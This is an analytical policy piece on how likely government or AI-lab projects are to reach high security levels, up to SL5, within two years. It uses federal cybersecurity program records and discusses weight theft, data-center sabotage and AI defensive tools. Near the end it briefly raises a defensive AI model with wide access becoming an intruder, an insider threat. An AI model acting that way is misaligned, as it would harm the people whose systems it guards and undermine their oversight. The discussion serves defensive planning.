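Past programs give a rough idea of what to expect if a project needs all its security controls within two years. The table combines results from civilian agencies.

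| Program | Order | Deadline | Met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDM: network security and data protection | November 2013 | June 2018 for network security | At most 2 of 23 agencies, in 2025 |
| Logging: all three tiers | August 2021 | August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies, in August 2023 |
| EDR on 80% of equipment | October 2021 | September 2023 | 16 of 23 agencies, in August 2023 |
| Zero trust: inventory of connected devices | January 2022 | September 2024 | 7 of 22 agencies, in 2026 |
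| Patching: known exploited flaws | 2021 | Usually two weeks | Roughly 65% of deadlines, in a 2024 study |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. CDM's 2018 target did not include data protection, so that row is somewhat harsh on agencies. The zero trust row covers only one part of the mandate, because OMB never published the share of agencies that met all its first goals. Patching is measured by deadlines, so that row can't be combined with the others.

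An agency's chance of meeting all four of the other requirements is at most 9 percent, the share for CDM and the lowest in the table. If success in each program were independent, the chance would be about one in 400. The true figure is probably in between, since a well-run agency should do better on everything. But success in one area has been a poor guide to success in another. The Small Business Administration reached the top logging tier in 2023, and two years later it was below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas.

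Even 9 percent is a high estimate for a two-year project, because agencies had more than eleven years to finish the CDM work, and two of the three agencies that met the logging deadline had started before the order. The chance that a project on existing agency networks will have everything working in two years is probably no more than a few percent.

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The last column of the table below estimates the chance that a project would have all the ordinary controls, such as strong login, full logs, EDR and prompt patching, within two years. These controls fall well short of SL5.

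| Comparison | Evidence | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad programs at large agencies | At most 7 of 22 agencies finished, years late in some cases | A few percent |
| Simple, repeatable tasks at large agencies | 16 of 23 agencies met the EDR target | 16% for five independent tasks |
| Newer systems at agencies | 3 of 8 cloud systems met all of GAO's criteria | One in three |
| Projects at the labs | Most Anthropic teams met its new criteria in about three months | One in two |

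The second row shows how hard it is to do everything on time. If an agency has a 70 percent chance of completing each of five tasks on time, and the tasks are independent, it has about a 17 percent chance of completing all five. If the tasks always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 70 percent.

The cloud systems are probably the best guide to a new government facility, since they are modern but agencies still run them. A one-in-three chance is a reasonable starting point, though it rests on only eight systems and GAO checked only three practices. This estimate assumes that the two years begin when the building opens. The odds would be much worse if they began with the decision to build, since construction can take well over a year.

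The estimate for labs is even less certain because it relies on Anthropic's own account of one project. That project left gaps that outsiders soon exploited, and government inspectors might find more unfinished work than the company reported. Still, labs can reassign engineers and buy equipment faster than any agency in the public record, so they should have the best chance of finishing ordinary controls in two years.

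Two weaknesses in this reasoning could change the estimates for a state project. A new site would lack the old systems that caused many of the delays, and no civilian agency has ever been able to start again from scratch. The most relevant government record, that of classified networks, is secret, and those networks may have done much better than civilian ones. The known failures at the CIA and the nuclear weapons agency are reasons not to assume they did, but there are too few to estimate a percentage.

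### The SL5 timetable

SL5 is much harder to achieve than the ordinary controls. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Their design keeps the project's network separate from the internet and places systems with direct access to the weights in even more isolated "enclaves," where only approved software can run. A limit on outgoing data, which RAND also recommends, is the final safeguard if the other defenses fail.

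Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of three years, so the target may have slipped slightly. The draft standard of March 2026 focuses on work with long lead times, such as construction and chip design, because nobody can do that work in six months.

The 2015 login sprint probably succeeded because agencies had already issued most of the smart cards. A lab could plausibly make a similar jump in security if it had already built the right facilities and bought the right chips, but not if it had only written a plan.

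The dates leave labs little time for delay. One expert told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers. If labs had begun in March 2026 and reached SL4 before starting on the data centers, they would have finished no earlier than late 2028, and possibly well into 2029 or later. They could save time by building the data centers while they worked toward SL4. But the standard is voluntary, and a contribution to it from a lab's security staff doesn't commit the lab to paying to meet it.

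Seven agencies that missed the 2023 logging deadline expected to finish up to three years late. A similar delay would push SL5 to 2031 or 2032. Under any of the three arrangements, a project that started with ordinary data centers would be very unlikely to reach SL5 in two years.

### Theft

These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the theft of weights. A project doesn't need every control to make copying a huge file difficult. It could start with the few servers that hold the weights, limit how fast data can leave them, and reduce the number of people with access. Anthropic did some of this in a few months. A new government facility could do it from the day it opened, if nobody kept a copy of the weights elsewhere.

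It is also hard to know how urgent the threat is. Lab insiders described regular thefts to Harris and Harris, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted may not qualify as thefts. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that the labs are safe, because a careful spy would leave no public record, but it is a reason to treat the insiders' claim with caution.

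Ideas remain harder to protect. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Protecting ideas requires changing how researchers work, which is closer to the broad reforms that agencies complete slowly. The state's investigative powers would help most here. But if a new facility hired its researchers from the labs, they would bring ideas that other countries might already have stolen.

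### Sabotage

A project can keep its secrets and still lose months of work if someone damages its power or cooling. Former special forces operators told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. The published report omits the method, so outsiders can't check the claim. The operators also said that simple additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Protecting data centers this way would be a narrow, repeatable job, and government guards and intelligence should make it easier.

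The hardware would take longer to secure. Servers contain a small controller chip that works even when the main machine is off and can give an attacker deep access. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of these chips. Replacing suppliers would take years, whether the government or a lab ran the project.

Data centers depend on industrial controls for power and cooling, and the closest federal comparison is discouraging. NNSA was weakest on this kind of equipment in GAO's 2022 review, and most civilian agencies have not finished the required work on their inventories of it. A new facility could install better equipment, but its security staff would have to protect the cooling system as carefully as the computers.

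Some defenses against theft could make sabotage more damaging. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each weight enclave in a single facility and use encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves. This makes theft harder, but work couldn't move quickly from a damaged site to another. A single national project would increase the danger if it put most of its computing power in one place. If several labs worked in different places, an attacker would have to hit more targets to stop American work altogether.

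### AI-driven defenses

AI tools can search code for flaws, watch for intruders and help write repairs. Attackers can use similar tools. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new ones faster, because defenders have to test a tool, get approval and coordinate its rollout across important systems.

A new AI tool could take two years or more to reach most machines on existing agency networks. The best comparison is endpoint detection and response (EDR), which took agencies nearly two years to deploy broadly. A tool that needed good logs would take longer at agencies that still don't collect them.

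Lab-run projects should adopt new security tools much faster than state-run ones. OpenAI introduced stronger monitoring of its models within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Labs also build many of the models these tools would use, so they can test a new model before anyone else can buy it. Labs could lose some of this advantage if government standards required outside approval for every update.

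A new facility built to SL5 would face a harder tradeoff between security and speed. Staff would have to test and sign all software before it entered the enclaves, and no tool could call a cloud service outside the network. These rules would block malicious code but also delay useful updates. The project might need months to approve a tool that an ordinary lab could start using in a week.

The delay would have some value, because a defensive AI model with wide access could itself become the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no defenses specific to it. In their network, AI models could run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, so a project could test a defensive tool there before letting it near the weights.
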